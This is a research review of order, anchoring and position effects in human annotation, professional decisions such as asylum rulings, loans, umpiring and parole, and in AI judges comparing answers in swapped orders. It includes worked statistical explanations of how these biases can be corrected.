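The tweet data came from *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), in which Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the labelling task. Every version covered the same 3,000 tweets.

| Version | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: for each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
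| C: for each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Versions B and C differ only in order, and so do D and E. When the two questions followed each other on every tweet, order had almost no effect on the share of tweets labelled offensive and changed the share labelled hate speech by 1.4 percentage points. Kern and colleagues report the hate speech difference as statistically significant, but by a rough calculation it is only about two standard errors. Order mattered more when people went through all their tweets for one question and then again for the other. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second, perhaps because they were tired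 by then.

Screen layout had the largest effect. With both labels on one screen, the share of offensive labels was about 7 points lower than in B or C, and the share of hate speech labels was about 2 points lower. Some raters may have chosen one label and moved on. The hate speech button always came first on that screen, so part of this difference could be an order effect. Kern and colleagues write that they should have included a version with the buttons reversed.

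They also describe an earlier experiment by Beck's group with a much larger effect, in which people marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Asking about hate speech first raised its rate in all three comparisons, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. The offensive label showed no consistent pattern.

### Models trained on the labels

Kern and colleagues then trained separate models on the labels from each version, using BERT, a small language model from 2018 that developers often adapt to classify text. They trained on 2,250 tweets, with ten runs per version, and tested on the remaining 750 against labels from all five versions. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on tweets with the label and tweets without it.

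For offensive language, the models from B, C, D and E scored 79.2%, 80.2%, 79.7% and 79.4%, and the model from A, the one-screen version, scored lowest at 77.2%. For hate speech, B scored highest at 70.4% and C lowest at 68.1%. The largest difference due to order was therefore 2.3 points, about the same as the effect of layout on the offensive-language models.

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual tweets. Kern and colleagues measured agreement between models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

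| Versions compared | What differs | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | Order of questions on each tweet | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| D and E | Order of the two passes | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| A and B | Mainly layout | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| A and C | Mainly layout | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Layout changed the offensive-language predictions more than order did. For hate speech, the two mattered about equally.

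The experiment didn't include a baseline for these figures. Different people labelled the tweets in each version, with only three labels per tweet, so models trained on labels from two groups using the same version would also have disagreed somewhat. The models also did no better on test labels from their own version, though they would be expected to if they had picked up its quirks. The experiment shows that the design of a labelling task can affect a trained model, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from order. The models were also small classifiers, which are very different from a preference model or a chat assistant.

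### Two null results

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found almost no order effect in survey data from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries said what they wanted from AI models and then rated the models' answers. Participants rated the importance of eight qualities, such as being factual or safe, from 0 to 100, and each person saw the qualities in a random order. Average ratings in later positions differed from those in the first position by at most 1.4 points, and the differences taken together were not statistically significant.

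This is a fairly precise null result. The margin of error on each shift is about 1.3 points, so an effect of 5 points would have been obvious. But the survey measured general priorities, and people may have more settled views on whether facts matter than on whether a particular tweet is hateful. Respondents also had little time to get tired, since there were only eight sliders.

At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the reply to their review and may then revise the score. Few scores change much, and one possible reason is anchoring, in which reviewers stay too close to their first score. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) reports a randomised trial of this with 108 researchers. One group reviewed a flawed version of a paper and could revise their scores after seeing a corrected version, while the other group saw only the corrected version.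 Anchoring would have left the first group's revised scores lower than the second group's, but the trial found no significant evidence of this.

A trial of that size could miss a modest effect. Its reviewers also had a clear reason to change their minds, because the flaw was gone. A rater who reads an AI-written critique of an answer they have already scored must instead decide whether the critique is right, and may find it easier to leave the score unchanged.

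### Judging before or after seeing an AI's suggestion

Many labelling projects now show people an AI's suggested label and ask them to correct it. The suggestion can anchor their judgement, and one obvious remedy is to have them judge each item before seeing the suggestion.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) supports the idea with an experiment on ordinary anchors. People saw a high or low number either before or after reading background information, then made an estimate. Their estimates were about 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the number came first and 68% when it came after the background, so the number influenced people less if they had already read the evidence. The paper reports an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, but its own averages imply about 0.79. Unlike an arbitrary number, though, an AI's suggestion may be right.

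Fogliato and colleagues used real advice to test the remedy of having people judge first. Online participants read a defendant's profile and estimated the risk of re-arrest. Some saw an AI's recommendation along with the profile, while others made their own estimate first and revised it after seeing the recommendation. The researchers concluded that the two groups performed similarly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the data and separated two skills: relying on the AI the right amount overall, and knowing in which cases to rely on it. Judging first seemed to help with the overall amount of reliance, but not necessarily with choosing the right cases. People who judge first may follow the AI less often whether it is right or wrong.

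People who judge first still move toward advice they see afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates from tissue images on their own and again with an AI's estimate in view. On average they moved 51% of the way from their own figure to the AI's, so an expert who said 40% and saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically end near 50%. They moved further under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes this as moderate anchoring, but moving halfway is also a sensible response to a second opinion that is about as accurate as one's own. Showing bias would require evidence that the experts gave the AI more weight than its accuracy justified.

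The order of an AI's successes and failures could also matter, if early mistakes teach people to distrust it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. The next seven were the same for everyone, and four of them were wrong. Whether the first three were correct made no meaningful difference to how well people handled the rest. However, one group saw seven errors in total and the other saw four, so the test didn't isolate the effect of order. Beck and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

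Participants in the 2025 experiment caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Everyone saw the AI's figure before judging, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more errors if they had worked out the answer first.

Asking raters for a judgment before showing them the AI's suggestion takes extra time, and there is little evidence that it improves their final answers. Its clearest benefit is a record of each rater's own judgment, which lets a developer measure how much the AI changed it.

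### Whether there is a preference to measure

A rater comparing two AI answers may have no settled view for the order to distort, whereas circles have a true size. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters commonly lack a settled view. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Many respondents had apparently never formed an opinion and answered anyway.

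PRISM contains similar cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues see no basis for a real preference in the greeting, but think the second person may have found the answer balanced one day and evasive another. They examined 44 repeated ratings of identical exchanges that differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 with the greeting and 14 with the Kanye West answer. They chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the proportions don't describe ratings in general.

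If a rater has no preference between two answers, which one came first could easily decide the choice. Order effects should therefore be largest when raters' preferences are weakest. Ghafouri and colleagues propose changing the order as one of four checks on whether a preference is real, but their main experiments use repeated and reworded prompts. An order effect doesn't show that a rater had no preference, since order also changed the scores of circles whose sizes were never in doubt.

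Their figure of 18.6%, from the harm ratings mentioned earlier, is the share of prompts for which the majority verdict, harmful or not, flips when the most inconsistent annotators are removed. It therefore provides no evidence about order effects. Someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will look very consistent, so removing inconsistent annotators may favour severe raters as well as those with firm opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better preference models.

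Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept the main reply, which is that weak preferences still carry information. If each of 100 people picks answer A three times out of four, A will win clearly even though no single vote is reliable. This reply doesn't apply to people who have no preference at all.

Chen and colleagues, also using PRISM, provide some support for the reply. A model that knew nothing about individual participants predicted which of two answers a person had rated higher in 65.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also found lasting differences in how much people reward longer answers. Yet when they split each person's conversations in half and estimated such tastes from each half, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated. A large set of ratings can therefore contain a clear signal even when a few conversations reveal little about any one person's taste. Part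 of the model's success could, however, reflect an order effect rather than preference, because its inputs included each answer's position on the screen.

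## Records of real rating and decision work

Companies, courts and sports leagues hold records of millions of judgments, often including who made each one and when. Researchers have to look for order effects after the fact, because these organizations kept the records for other purposes.

The usual method is to check whether a rater's last label helps to predict the next one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, fitted this equation to labels from paid online workers:

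label = b₀ + b₁ × previous label + b₂ × true value + noise

The "true value" is an expert's label or, failing that, the average score from many workers. If raters respond only to the item in front of them, b₁ should be zero. A positive b₁ means labels lean towards the previous label, which suggests anchoring. A negative b₁ means they lean away from it, which suggests contrast or the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that chance evens out over short runs. A rater with this belief who has just marked three answers safe may expect the next one to be unsafe before reading it.

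### Labels from online workers

In two of the datasets, workers chose between two labels. The first task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and the second was to decide which of two events happened first. After excluding workers who gave every item the same label, Mathur and colleagues found a b₁ of −0.19 for the first task and −0.51 for the second. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the odds when there are two labels, a worker with an even chance of choosing "true" after a "false" would have about a 45% chance of choosing it after a "true" in the first task and 38% in the second. With all workers included, neither coefficient was distinguishable from zero, probably because workers who give every item the same label raise b₁.

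Scores for machine translations showed the opposite sign. Workers rated each translation on a 100-point slider, and b₁ was 0.03 for reliable workers and 0.19 for those who had failed quality checks. Among reliable workers, b₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, as expected if they were still learning the scale at the start. It did not fall among workers who had failed the checks. In a fourth dataset, of emotion ratings for news headlines, reliable workers showed no significant effect. They gave six other ratings between consecutive ratings of the same emotion, which may have weakened any influence.

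The translation estimate of b₁ could be too small or too large. Everyone who rated a batch saw it in the same order, so the average score used as the true value includes any bias they shared, which makes b₁ too small. But a worker who is briefly more generous will give neighbouring items high scores even without anchoring, which makes b₁ too large.

Because the workers shared an order, averaging their scores also removed only part of the bias. Translations scored higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one, by 0.18 standard deviations with one worker per translation and by 0.12 with the average of 15. Mathur and colleagues expect this to matter little in comparisons of whole translation systems, because each system's output appears after both good and bad items. Scores for individual translations remain biased, however, and developers use those scores to train automatic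 scoring models. Preference models also learn from individual labels. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order.

### Search results at Microsoft

Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, looked for similar patterns in the labelling behind Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Their main data came from raters who judged web pages on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to 0–100. These raters earned an hourly wage, read tens of pages of guidelines, passed a test and faced regular audits, so they resemble professional AI raters more than casual online workers do.

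Average scores varied with the time of day, from 3.8 points below the overall mean in the hours after midnight to 2.7 points above it during the day. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for differences between raters. Two versions of a search engine seldom differ by more than a few points, so if raters judge the old version's results at night and the new version's at midday, the timing could determine which version scores higher. An AI developer runs the same risk when comparing a new model's answers with labels collected earlier for an old model.

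Scores also rose by about 1.1 points for each hour a rater worked, while raters spent less time on each label and varied their scores less. Thomas and colleagues suspect fatigue, since assuming a page is adequate is easier than checking it. But at night, scores fell as raters worked longer, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Familiarity also raised scores, by about half a point each time a rater saw another page from the same website.

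To look for anchoring, Thomas and colleagues compared the first label in each working session with the later ones. When the first label was "perfect", later "perfect" labels were 47% more common than usual. When it was "bad", later "bad" labels were 9% more common. Some of this must come from differences between raters, because a lenient rater will tend to start with "perfect" and go on using it. But leniency alone would keep the match rate steady through the session, so its decline is better evidence of anchoring. The second label matched the first more often than the third did, and soon after the tenth label, matches were no more common than usual.

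Earlier studies that Thomas and colleagues cite found effects in opposite directions. In one, people who had judged 20 high-quality documents scored the next 28 lower, a contrast effect. In another, people who had just seen a single perfect document were more likely to call the next one perfect too. The length of the opening run may explain the difference, but the studies also differed in other ways.

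Microsoft also asked people to choose between two pages of search results shown side by side. In one pair, the only difference was that one page had a white background and the other a glaring green one. Among 1,000 untrained raters, 32% preferred the green page when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. In a larger set of about 5,000 ordinary pairs, experienced raters saw each pair five times in each arrangement, and the left-hand page gained only about 2%. Training may have reduced the effect, but the material also differed. Both tests balanced the two arrangements, so they are much firmer evidence of an order effect than the time-of-day figures.

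### A better start for raters

If the first few items have the most influence, a project could choose them carefully and discard their labels. Toker, Sarne and Schler tested this in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, with 1,640 online annotators in 17 experimental groups scoring how positive customer reviews were from 1 to 5. They used the average score from more than 120 people who each saw the reviews in a random order as the true value.

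Annotators who began with very negative reviews gave higher scores overall, and those who began with very positive reviews gave lower ones. This is a contrast effect, because the scores moved away from the opening reviews, though Toker and colleagues call it anchoring. Without a warm-up, errors were 19% larger on the first five reviews than on the last five.

They then trained a simple model to predict from the first three reviews whether an annotator's later errors would be above or below the median. It was right 61% of the time, little better than a coin toss, but they drew some rules from it for choosing those three reviews. The first should not be extreme, the second should be very negative, the third should be near the middle of the scale, and people should largely agree about the last two. With three warm-up reviews chosen this way, the average error on the next 15 fell from 0.58 to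 0.47 points, not counting the error that whole-number scores make unavoidable. Three random warm-up reviews reduced it only to 0.54. The rules came from food reviews, but they also cut errors by about a quarter on hotel reviews.

Toker and colleagues added participants to some groups until the differences were statistically significant, which makes false positives more likely. The improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared in three sets of reviews and the reported p-values were very small. The benefit to a full-time rater is less clear. Annotators without a warm-up were about as accurate after 15 reviews as the others were from the start, so a warm-up would add little to overall accuracy in a session of several hundred items.

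### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Online workers lose little when they mislabel something. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, ran the same kind of regression on decisions people made in their own professions. In all three professions, a "yes" made the next "yes" less likely.

| Decision | Group | Change in the chance of a "yes" after a "yes" |
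|---|---|---|
| Granting asylum in the US | All judges | −0.5 percentage points |
| Granting asylum in the US | Judges without extreme grant rates, similar cases on the same day | −3.3 points |
| Approving a loan in India | All officers, with no reward for accuracy | −8 points |
| Approving a loan in India | Officers with moderate approval rates, with no reward for accuracy | −23 points |
| Calling a strike in baseball | All umpires | −0.9 points |

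The asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 judges between 1985 and 2013. The 3.3-point figure comes from narrowing the sample in steps. It is more informative for close cases because judges who refuse nearly everyone have little room to react to the previous case. Judges in the narrowed sample were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two refusals.

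The regression coefficient also gives an estimate of how many decisions would have gone the other way. Let a be the overall share of grants and d the drop after a grant. After a grant, the rate is too low by d × (1 − a), and after a refusal it is too high by d × a. Weighting each error by how often it occurs gives

share of decisions changed = 2 × d × a × (1 − a)

With a drop of 3.3 percentage points and a grant rate of 40%, the result is about 1.6% of decisions, which matches the estimate Chen and colleagues report for this group. Nobody can identify these decisions because there is no independent record of who deserved asylum.

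The loan data came from a field experiment in which experienced bank staff reviewed old applications, six per session, in random order. The researchers knew how each loan had turned out. The effects were largest when officers earned 20 rupees for every approval, good or bad, and nothing for a rejection. When officers were paid for accuracy instead, the drop among those with moderate approval rates shrank from 23 points to about 5.

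The experiment's one flaw was that most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so after a good loan only three of the remaining five were good, compared with four of five after a bad one. A perfect officer would therefore have been 20 points less likely to approve a loan after an approval. But these officers approved 78% of good loans and 62% of bad ones. At that accuracy, the design should produce a drop of only about half a point, too little to explain the drops of 8 and 23 points.

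When a baseball batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call the pitch a strike if it passed through a defined zone and a ball if it didn't. Cameras record where each pitch went, so researchers can compare calls on pitches in the same place. Across about 1.5 million calls, umpires were slightly less likely to call a strike after calling one. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the zone than for obvious ones. Pitchers also respond to earlier calls, but they tended to throw another strike after a called strike, which would hide the effect rather than create it.

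Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. If contrast were the cause, a decision should depend on how good the previous case was as well as on how it was decided, and they found no reliable sign of this among asylum judges and loan officers. But their measures of quality were imperfect, and they accept that they can't rule contrast out. Among umpires, the effect was stronger after correct calls than after mistakes, which counts against the idea that they were making up for a doubtful call against one team.

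In these records and in the first two datasets of Mathur and colleagues, people making two-way choices tended to alternate, whereas translation scores and Bing labels shifted towards earlier ones. The type of response may matter, but it doesn't determine the direction of the effect, because Toker's annotators and the Behavioural Insights Team's reviewers used rating scales but their ratings shifted away from earlier ones.

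### The parole-board dispute

The best-known and most disputed study of order in real decisions is a 2011 paper by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. They reported that Israeli parole judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time just after a break. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and rose again after the next break. According to Good Authority's *Jerome Frank vindicated*, the data covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. One interpretation was that tired or hungry judges default to refusing, the easy option.

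That interpretation holds only if early and late cases in a session are alike. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice*, the legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski suspected that the judges had arranged their cases without the researchers realising. Levav replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard then reported that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last within each session. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. This ordering would lower the success rate over a session even if the judges never tired. But it can't explain the whole pattern. If every prisoner with a lawyer went first, the rate would fall from 35% to 15%, while the observed rate fell from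 65% to almost nothing.

Andreas Glöckner raised the separate problem that judges may plan how long a session lasts. If granting parole takes longer than refusing it, a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will leave mostly refusals for the end. Session length can also distort the figures by itself. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* notes that the number of cases varied from session to session, so the latest positions contain few cases. Only sessions with many cases reach those positions, and the cases in such sessions may well be quick refusals.

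In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected new data from the same boards and found a similar but weaker decline. The decline remained among prisoners with lawyers and among those without, and 11 other recorded characteristics were balanced across positions. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little evidence that planned session lengths were the main cause. These checks make an order effect more plausible, but they cover only what the files record. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the 2011 study, so this is not an independent replication. The original drop of 65 points is a poor guide to the size of any real effect.

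### What random queues would fix

If each rater's queue is in random order, a case is unrelated to the item before it, so lawyers, prisons and surges of similar applications can't create a false order effect. US asylum courts come fairly close to this, because they assign cases to judges at random and each judge takes them in order of arrival. Any remaining trend, such as a wave of refugees from one war, would make neighbouring decisions more alike and so reduce the alternation that Chen and colleagues found.

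When items are queued at random, those that follow good items should be as good on average as those that follow bad ones, so a researcher can also detect an order effect without knowing the true values.

The previous label is still not random, because it depends on the rater's mood as well as the item. One remedy is to replace it in the regression with other people's average score for the previous item. The rater's mood can't affect that average, so any link between the average and the rater's next score is more likely to come from the sequence.

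The same person or item also appears many times in these records. Lenient raters say yes to almost everything, so one yes usually follows another and b₁ is positive even without an order effect. Subtracting each rater's average overcorrects in short sessions, for the same reason that, in a set of six loans with four good ones, a good loan is less likely after another good one. Chen and colleagues mainly used each person's average from other decisions instead.

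Clustering can also make results look too certain. The translation data contain about 90,000 scores but only 1,200 items, and each item always follows the same neighbour within its batch. Separate random queues would give each item many different neighbours. But raters could still choose when to work or quit, so if careful raters leave early, the scores at late positions will still come from a different group of people.

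### What records add to experiments

Records can reveal effects too small for most experiments to detect. A trial would need over 80,000 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.9-point difference like the umpires'. A bias this small hardly matters for a single label, but it can matter to a developer choosing between two nearly equal models.

These records also show how order affects professionals. Experience reduces the effect. Asylum judges with more than eight years on the bench alternated less than newer ones. Higher stakes don't reliably reduce it. Umpires alternated slightly more at important moments in a game, and asylum judges showed the effect in decisions that could send someone back to persecution. Pay that rewarded accuracy greatly reduced the effect among loan officers, which is relevant to AI projects that pay raters for each item they finish.

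Search results and translations are more like AI answers than asylum claims are. But raters of chat assistants usually compare two answers instead of scoring one, so the size of the effect may be different. Developers could measure it in their own data if they recorded who gave each label, when, and at what position in the queue.

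## Tests of AI judges with the order changed

Swap tests on AI judges are cheap enough that researchers can run thousands of them. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* used 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four language models summarised every article, giving six pairs of summaries per article and 1,200 pairs in all. Four judges compared each pair in both orders and had to pick a winner each time.

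The researchers first reduced a competing bias toward longer summaries. The longer summary won 74% of comparisons between the models' first drafts, so they had the models rewrite each summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary then won 57%. Each judge also saw two layouts, one with the article above the summaries and one with it below. The table shows how often a judge picked the same position in both orders, and so chose a different summary each time.

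| Judge | Article above: first slot twice | Article above: second slot twice | Article below: first slot twice | Article below: second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

Together, the two kinds of flip ranged from 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b, article below) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1, article above). A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would flip on 50% of pairs, so a high rate doesn't prove a position bias. The direction of the flips is more informative, because coin tosses would favour each slot equally often. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot twice on 52% of pairs and the second slot twice on 1%. With the article below, GPT-OSS-120b's flips were almost evenly split, which looks more like inconsistent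 judgment than a preference for one slot.

Judges picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs in only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets of three summaries. In those sets, the verdicts were almost always coherent, forming a Condorcet cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) at most 1.7% of the time.

### Why judges favour different slots

In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, more flips favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article was above and the second when it was below. Only GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in both layouts, as a judge that prefers whatever it read last would. A summary may be easier to check when it is next to the article, but the researchers didn't test this.

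Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, report one judge that does not fit the pattern. Their judges also compared news summaries, with the source text above the summaries and ties allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on only one, although the first summary was next to the source. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second slot, by 273 pairs to 27, in line with the table. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured it by only 68 to 38.

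In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, with every pair of chatbot answers shown in both orders. The order effects differed widely in size, and some judges favoured the answer shown first while others favoured the one shown second.

Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect position bias. When the summary researchers added "Equal" as a possible verdict, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose it for only one of the 1,200 pairs with the article above. But it chose the first slot in 85% of its verdicts, up from 76%, and was inconsistent on 70% of pairs, up from 53%. Position bias therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a developer needs to measure it with the prompt that will produce the labels.

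### Separating quality from position

Suppose answer A is slightly better than answer B. On the log-odds scale, where 0 means an even chance, the quality gap adds 0.2 in A's favour, and the judge's bias adds 0.6 in favour of whichever answer comes first.

| Order | Log-odds that A wins | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 69% |
| A second | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | 40% |

The bias has opposite signs in the two orders, so averaging 0.8 and −0.4 cancels it out and leaves the quality gap, 0.2. Half the difference between the two values is the bias, 0.6. With a quality gap of 0.2, an unbiased judge would pick A 55% of the time.

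Averaging the percentages instead gives 54.6%, or log-odds of about 0.18. The error is tiny here but grows with the bias. If the gap is 1 and the bias is 3, A wins 98% of the time when first and 12% when second. Averaging the log-odds still recovers the gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance for A. Averaging the percentages gives 55%, close to a tie. Percentages can't exceed 100, so when the bias is strong, a difference in quality changes them very little.

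A single verdict is only a letter, though, and has no log-odds to average. A developer can read the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A and B, if the provider reveals them, or repeat the comparison many times. Cai and colleagues' method, DIAL, instead combines verdicts on many pairs. It gives each item i (in their data, a chatbot) a quality score s_i and each judge a single bias b:

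log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j + b if i comes first, or s_i − s_j − b if i comes second

The method then finds the scores and biases that make the observed verdicts most likely. The judge favours the first slot if b is positive and the second if b is negative.

Cai and colleagues prove that this can work even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A. Adding the three log-odds cancels all the quality scores and leaves 3b, so the bias can be estimated. The method fails if two new chatbots always come first against two old ones and the developer makes no other comparisons. If the judge favors the new chatbots, the developer can't tell whether that is because they are better or because they come first, however much data is collected in that arrangement.

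In one test, Cai and colleagues kept every comparison in one order but only 5% of the reversed copies. Methods that didn't account for order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while DIAL stayed stable. DIAL's main simplification is to assume that a judge has the same bias on every pair. When the researchers simulated biases that varied from pair to pair, the typical error in the estimated b rose from 0.04 to 0.11, compared with 0.68 when they ignored the bias. The model also can't represent ties, so they discarded the 7% to 11% of judgments that were ties.

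DIAL has a second stage that uses a small set of human comparisons to adjust the scores, because a judge without position bias can still disagree with people.

### Why close pairs flip most

A judge that always picks the answer with the higher log-odds changes its choice when the order is swapped exactly when the quality gap is smaller than its position bias. With a bias of 0.6, it would change its choice at a gap of 0.2 but not at a gap of 2.

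*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested AI judges with SAGE, a set of 650 questions. Each question had six answers, written by six models of very different ability in the easy version and by one capable model in the hard version. Thirteen judges compared every pair of answers to a question in both orders, which came to about 19,500 judgments per judge in each version.

All thirteen judges were less consistent on the hard version. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent, was inconsistent on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones. GPT-5-Chat was inconsistent on 14% and 44%, and Llama-3.1-8B on 22% and 57%. The average rose from 15% to 41%. The hard version is more like AI training, where a judge often chooses between several answers from the same model.

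Some of this increase is probably due to chance. SAGE ran the judges at their default settings, which let verdicts vary between identical requests, and its score counts every inconsistency, whatever the cause. A judge that picks A with exactly the probabilities in the formula would flip on 54% of pairs when the gap is 0.2 and the bias is 0.6, and on 50% with no bias. When the gap is 2, it would flip on 24% with the bias and 21% without it. The size of the gap therefore affects the flip rate much more than a moderate bias does. The bias is easier to see in the direction of the flips. With a gap of 0.2 and a bias of 0.6, the judge would pick the first slot both times on 41% of pairs and the second slot both times on 12%.

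The SAGE researchers suggest that judges are also inconsistent because they change their criteria from one pair to the next. When they had a judge write one rubric (a set of scoring criteria) for each question and use it for every pair of answers, inconsistency fell by 16%. Taking the majority verdict of three different models helped a little, but having copies of one model debate the answers reduced consistency in three of four tests.

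The Guardian summaries are only weak evidence against SAGE. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, pairs that caused flips averaged 0.876 and the others 0.868, a negligible difference. But nearly all of these summaries were alike, so the study couldn't compare close pairs with distant ones. Similar text can also differ greatly in quality, for example if one summary gets a key number wrong.

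People are inconsistent on these tasks too. When 20 graduate students judged some of the SAGE pairs, with a different student for each order, their verdicts conflicted on 15% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones. These rates include ordinary disagreement between two people, so they don't directly measure position bias.

### What a flip reveals

Under a common rule, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and a flip counts as a tie. For the pair with a gap of 0.2 and a bias of 0.6, one comparison in each order gives A a win 28% of the time, B a win 19% of the time and a tie 54% of the time. If the developer then discards the ties, A has 60% of the remaining wins, although an unbiased judge would pick it only 55% of the time. Under the formula, if the two verdicts are independent, keeping only consistent wins doubles the gap in log-odds, here from 0.2 to 0.4. A preference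 model trained on the remaining pairs would learn the doubled gap.

With a strongly biased judge, the rule mostly hides real preferences. When the gap is 1 and the bias is 3, the verdict flips on 87% of pairs, so a developer would record those pairs as ties even though an unbiased judge would pick A 73% of the time. Some judges are more biased than that. Zhang and colleagues' bias parameter is half the size of DIAL's b. Converted to DIAL's scale, their estimates are about −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all in favour of the second slot. For Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick the answer in the first slot half the time, that answer would need to be good enough to win 99% of unbiased comparisons.

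The opposing view is that a flip means the judge is indifferent, so counting it as a tie loses little information. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* suggests that judges fall back on position when they can barely tell two summaries apart. The SAGE results fit this, and so does a breakdown by criterion. With ties allowed and some preparation before the comparison, judges gave different verdicts in the two orders on 43% of comparisons of how informative the summaries were, but on only 4% of comparisons of fluency. When both summaries read well, judges tended to call a tie in both orders, but deciding which one kept the more important facts is harder.

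Letting judges call a tie reduced full flips in seven of the eight settings. But judges often called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other, and total inconsistency rose in six of the eight. For GPT-5-mini with the article above, full flips fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, while another 26% were a tie in one order only. If flips were only disguised ties, the tie option should have removed most of them. A flip shows that the quality gap was small compared with the judge's bias and random variation, but not that it was small in absolute terms, as it would be if the judge were indifferent.

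In the preparation that worked best, the judge first assessed each summary on its own, then compared the two in both orders using the same written assessments. Combined with a tie option, this reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65% across the eight settings, compared with judging by the same criteria without either change. But judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. The study had no human ratings, so nobody knows how many of the ties were correct.

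Despite these problems, a developer who wants to measure indifference has to allow ties. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal it. A judge that picks A 60% of the time may always have a preference, or it may be indifferent 90% of the time and prefer A in 60% of the remaining cases.

### The order of the rubric

When a judge scores one answer at a time, it doesn't see one answer before another, but the score descriptions in its rubric still have an order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six judges a list describing each score from 1 to 5 and had them score every text ten times with the list in different orders. Each score appeared twice in each place on the list, so a judge that ignored order would choose the score in each place 20% of the time.

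On two datasets with human ratings, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first description 26% and 28% of the time. Gemma-3-27B picked the last one 29% and 31% of the time, and the first one 14% and 12%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B picked each position about equally often. The judges saw the same prompts, so the difference in which position they favored came from the models.

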